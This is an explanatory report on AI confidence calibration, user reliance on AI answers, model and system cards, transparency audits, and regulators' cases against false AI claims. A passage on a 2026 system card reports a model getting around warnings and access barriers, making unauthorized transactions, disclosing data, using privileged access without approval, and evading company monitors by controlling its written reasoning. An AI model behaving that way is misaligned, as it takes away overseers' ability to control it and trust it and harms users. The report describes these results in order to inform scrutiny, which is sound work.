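Steyvers and colleagues took their probabilities from inside the models. A user who asks a chatbot how sure it is gets a number that the model writes as text, which can also be wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, from Claude Haiku 3 to OpenAI's o3, to state a probability for their answers on several sets of questions. The models claimed 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, so a user who believed them would have overestimated their accuracy by 9 percentage points.

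The error depended on how hard the questions were. To vary difficulty without changing the task, the researchers asked each model to guess when a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probabilities. For guesses within one year, the models' stated probability of being right was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, the models were underconfident.

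Such errors make stated confidence less informative to users, because it varies less than actual accuracy. The five models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions, with an average confidence of 53.5% and an accuracy of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an accuracy of 52.8%. All 11 models are older than the leading models of December 2026, so the size of the error is probably out of date. The comparison suggests that the error was already shrinking, although averages can hide errors that cancel out.

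### Numbers, explanations and a simple rule

Even an accurate probability helps only if people use it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's answer and reported separately what people did when it was right and when it was wrong. In one study, 80 people each solved ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose the questions so that the AI got six right. In another, 80 people did the same with visual puzzles and other models, and 20 more worked without AI.

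| What people saw | Task | Agreed with a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and the AI's explanation | Visual puzzles | 84% | 16% |
| Answer and probabilities | Visual puzzles | 76% | 38% |
| Answer only | LSAT | 63% | 28% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | LSAT | 89% | 48% |
| Answer and probabilities | LSAT | 55% | 35% |

On the LSAT questions, the AI's explanations improved both figures. That is better calibration in the full sense, and more than any warning achieved. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with explanations and 48.5% with the answer alone. On the visual puzzles, probabilities seemed to help people catch errors and explanations seemed to make them harder to catch, but with 20 people per group these differences were not statistically significant.

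Explanations may work better on the LSAT because the reader has the whole argument on the page and can spot a bad step, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. This is only a guess, and the evidence elsewhere is less favorable to explanations. Blanchard and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

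In a smaller study of the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues told 27 people that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made them more confident. If the AI was also right 76% of the time on these puzzles, people would have done much better by copying every answer. People evidently don't always use a system's overall accuracy, even when they know it.

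For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and kept the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. The researchers calculated this afterward from the same answers, so the rule might do worse on new ones. The result still suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that people did not fully use.

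### Who checks

Warnings and hedges are mostly meant to get people to check answers, but some people hardly ever do. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that the researchers had set up to answer correctly half the time. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on anything about the answer itself. Some participants still relied too much on the chatbot and others too little, even though they could easily check its answers.

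People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot's tone was warm than when it was neutral. A developer that adds a disclaimer to a friendlier chatbot may therefore be trying to reduce misplaced trust that the friendlier tone increased.

People who consulted another AI system tended to answer more accurately, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This result may overstate the advantage of checking with a second chatbot, because the researchers had written the wrong answers in advance and a second system was not especially likely to repeat them. Two real chatbots trained on much of the same text may well make the same mistake, and a user who gets the same wrong answer twice will be more confident in it.

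## Do published test results and rules against false claims correct beliefs?

Users learn from warnings that an AI system makes mistakes, but rarely how many. Developers test their models before release and publish many of the results. If those results reached users, they could replace a vague impression with a number. Regulators can also act against companies whose claims go beyond their evidence. Researchers have studied developers' publications in some detail, but they have hardly studied whether publishing results or punishing companies changes what people believe.

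### What developers publish

A model card is a document in which a developer reports a model's tests, intended uses and limits. A system card does the same for the whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing system cards, on the grounds that risk arises from the data, the model and the product together. In practice the two names overlap. OpenAI publishes system cards, and Google publishes model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes them as "simple, structured overviews" and lists seven that Google published or updated between late August and early November 2026.

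AI companies have not always published test results on time. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although the company had promised governments that it would disclose its models' capabilities and limits. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the card was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published it a week later.

Some cards contain little that a user could act on. The September card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states under known limitations that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations". (Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as language models.) This warning applies to every chatbot on the market. It doesn't help a buyer find out whether this model admits ignorance or guesses, though Artificial Analysis measured guessing rates from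 4% to 59% across models in late 2026.

### The card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, is far more specific. It reports these limits, among others, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison:

| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier, at maximum effort | 19% of runs | 64% of runs |
| Made an unauthorized transaction in an office test, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 4.3% | 7.4% |
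| Disclosed data it should not have, in the same tests | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| Score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations | 36.6 out of 100 | 33.1 out of 100 |

OpenAI also states that Astra sometimes uses privileged access during engineering work without clear approval. The one change for the worse it reports is that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, so it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to.

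The office tests use ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files to provoke mistakes, so their rate of unauthorized purchases, one errand in 23, does not show how often a user should expect Astra to make one. Similarly, OpenAI measured hallucinations on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warns that the resulting rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on these conversations. A user can conclude that Astra will probably be wrong about her taxes less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but cannot tell how often it will be wrong.

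The card is better suited to judging whether the model is safe to release. Its opening summary makes seven points, on topics such as hacking ability, resistance to manipulation and behavior toward teenagers. To OpenAI's credit, two of them report a new danger or a deterioration, but none covers how often the model gives a wrong answer.

OpenAI opens its launch announcement by calling Astra the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world. It reports the FrontierMath score, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, and says that the model handles the most demanding professional work with unrivaled accuracy and judgment. None of the limits in the table appears in this opening. OpenAI also published a separate safety overview that ends by referring readers to the full card, which is roughly 40,000 words long with its appendices.

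A score in an announcement can also depend on conditions that the headline omits. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested the successor model GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The model scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

OpenAI changed the card after the launch. On September 9, it added that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and on September 22 it corrected Astra's health scores because it had run those tests with a wrong setting. Revising a card in public is good practice, but people who formed their opinion of Astra on launch day probably didn't go back to read the change log.

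### What the audits found

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with the requirements in 26 sets of ethical guidelines. Almost all of the cards stated what the model was for, but fewer discussed its limits or the uses to avoid. None explained the developers' compromises, for example between accuracy and fairness. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may treat the cards as marketing.

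The sample was only ten cards, all from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But the researchers picked five of them from cards that earlier studies had praised, so the sample is probably better than average. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores, and many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. Even the scores need caution, since *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what others measured when using the models.

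Tests by outsiders would help correct inflated beliefs, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside testers only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to report publicly on what their systems can and can't do, and to support initiatives that help citizens understand the technology's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

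| Company | Share of the 30 items met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Nine others, including IBM and Nvidia | 37% to 53% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average | 53% |

All 16 companies met the item on reporting capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. None met the item on helping citizens understand AI. At least four, including OpenAI and Apple, also got no credit for reporting limitations, because the researchers counted only limits specific to the model, not those of AI in general. By that rule, Google's sentence about hallucinations would not count either.

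A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient evidence in a company's own documents, which doesn't prove that the company did nothing. Scoring was also difficult. Some of the promises were vague, and the two researchers who scored each item separately agreed on 76% of the items before the whole team settled the rest. The results are nearly two years old, and the Astra card now reports many limits specific to the model. Still, any company that had run a large public education program by the end of 2024 would have had strong reason to document it.

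The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure, scores developers on 100 items, from the data and computing power behind a model to its risks and effects on society. According to the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on the field, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the 2025 edition, which revised the items and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Much of the index also covers matters such as training data, which would not help a user judge whether to trust a chatbot with a tax question, so a higher average would not necessarily correct beliefs about what AI can do.

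### What "above human average" means

Even a complete model card can mislead readers if its comparisons are unclear. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers sometimes report that a model scores "above human average" without saying how expert the people were. Outscoring the average adult on a biology test is much easier than outscoring the average biologist, but the same headline could describe both results.

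Twenty-three experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies helped develop STREAM, a standard for reporting tests. Under the standard, a developer that compares a model with people has to report who they were, how it recruited them and got them to do their best, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer that doesn't make this comparison has to explain why and offer another reference point. Developers should also report the exact version of the model, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong.

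Under these rules, SimpleBench's maintainers would have had to state, next to their claim that humans outperform models, that it was based on nine people.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard only for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, though they expect it to extend easily to other fields. It grades how a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a different reporting format, warns that developers could present a high score for completeness as evidence of good testing. The standard is also written for specialists. Its definitions would reach other people only if press releases and headlines kept them, and evidence from health news suggests that this would happen only if the definitions were in the first sentence.

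### A market for lemons

Nobody has tested whether reading a real model card makes people's expectations more accurate. The closest evidence is an experiment in which people chose among AI systems of very different quality. In economics, a "market for lemons" is one where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones (lemons). Buyers then pay only what an average product is worth, so sellers of good products leave and the average quality falls.

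Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, had 330 people make 30 decisions each, ten on whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Correct answers earned a small bonus, and participants learned after each decision whether it was right.

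The researchers set good systems to be right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and participants did not know how many. The pool changed after every decision, so participants could not find one good system and stay with it.

The experiment had three levels of disclosure. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. These lemons did well on a test but failed in use, as a model can when the test doesn't resemble the work. A third group, which faced nine lemons, also saw the quality of the data behind each system and could identify the good one with certainty from the two figures together.

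The two columns on right answers are calculated from this design. The other two contain the researchers' observations of how often participants handed a decision to AI and how much seeing the scores helped them.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Right answers from a system picked at random | Right answers from a system picked among the high scorers | Decisions handed to AI, with or without scores | Extra right answers in ten decisions when people saw scores |
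|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

An imperfect score was useful when at least some of the systems were good. With six lemons, it raised the result of using AI from 45%, which is below what people manage alone, to 65%, which is above it. With nine lemons, a high score was usually misleading, because three of the four high scorers were lemons.

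The scores improved people's choice of system but did not reliably change how often they used AI. Participants who saw no scores used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. Erlei and colleagues also asked them to estimate the number of lemons. Their estimates were too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and did not improve significantly over the 30 decisions. This fits the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues measured.

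Full disclosure helped most, adding about three right answers in every ten decisions compared with no disclosure. But participants still handed over only 58% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. Handing over all 30 decisions would have given them about five more right answers. They may have overrated their own skill, preferred to stay in control or doubted the label, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. The group had only 30 people, so the 58% is approximate, but it suggests that people can underuse a good system even when it is accurately labelled.

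The sizes of these effects won't carry over to real products. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is much worse than a coin flip, and anyone who did the opposite of its advice would be right 85% of the time. Lemons among real products are usually mediocre, so avoiding them would help people less. The scores in the experiment were also short, comparable and in the same place for every system, whereas a real buyer has to compare a 40,000-word card with a one-sentence list of limitations.

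Real developers also choose which scores to show. Erlei and colleagues review evidence on disclosure in other markets. When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier food use them and makers of less healthy food often don't, while compulsory labels expose the less healthy products too. Prominent hygiene grades moved diners toward cleaner restaurants. Compulsory reporting can backfire, since public scores for health care providers also affected which patients they took on. The evidence from food and restaurants suggests that a compulsory figure on the product itself, such as the error rate on a standard set of everyday questions, would reach more people than another section in the card.

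### Orders against false claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings cases against deceptive advertising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings cases against companies that mislead investors, including through AI washing. Most of these cases end in a settlement, so the table lists what the regulators alleged.

| Company and regulator | Claim | What the regulator alleged | What the order required |
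|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, FTC, 2024–25 | Its chatbot was a "robot lawyer" | The company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer | Pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and make no such claim without evidence |
| Evolv, FTC, 2024 | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects | The scanners missed weapons and stopped people over harmless objects | Stop unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts |
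| Workado, FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was right 53% of the time on general text | Keep evidence for accuracy claims, email customers about the case, and report on compliance |
| Delphia, SEC, 2024 | It used clients' data and AI to choose investments | It had no such system | Stop the violations and pay $225,000 |
| Presto Automation, SEC, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Stop the violations, with no fine |

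Unusually, both the advertised and the tested accuracy are public in the Workado case. A customer who believed the advertisement would have overestimated the detector's accuracy by 45 percentage points, because the company had built it for academic writing but sold it for all kinds of writing. The FTC's remedy was also the best suited to correcting beliefs, because it sent the correction to people who had bought the product. Stopping an advertisement protects new customers but doesn't correct the beliefs of people who have already read it. In the landing-page experiment, people kept part of a false first impression even after using the chatbot.

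The SEC's orders against Delphia and Presto corrected the record for investors, but a drive-through customer impressed by Presto's system had no reason to read an SEC order. Both cases were also about whether AI was doing the work at all, and they set no standard for how accurate an AI system has to be before a company may praise it.

In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a writing assistant, saying that its original complaint did not support a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. That case was about the tool's ability to generate fake customer reviews, not exaggerated claims about what it could do. Under the same leadership, the FTC had made the Workado order final in August 2025, so the withdrawal did not mean that companies could advertise accuracy they had not measured.

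In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not telling users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to clearer and more prominent notices. The trials of fixed disclaimers give little reason to expect that such notices will change how people treat the chatbot's answers. Erlei and colleagues describe a rule in the European Union's AI Act that providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The same doubt applies to this rule, because a label of that kind had no detectable effect in the experiment on flattering chatbots.

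None of these orders required a company or regulator to measure customers' beliefs before and after the correction, and no published study appears to have done so. In the California case against Tesla, the company's expert surveyed buyers about the product names, but the survey measured their confusion only once, not whether the new names reduced it. The FTC could learn much more at little cost. For example, Workado could have asked a few hundred customers, before emailing them and again a month later, how many texts out of a hundred the detector would classify correctly.

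Rules against false advertising also correct beliefs only when people expect too much of a product. A company breaks no law when its customers expect too little, so no regulator will order it to send them a correction. People who underestimate a system have to rely on the company's own advertising to learn that it has improved, and they have good reason to distrust that advertising.
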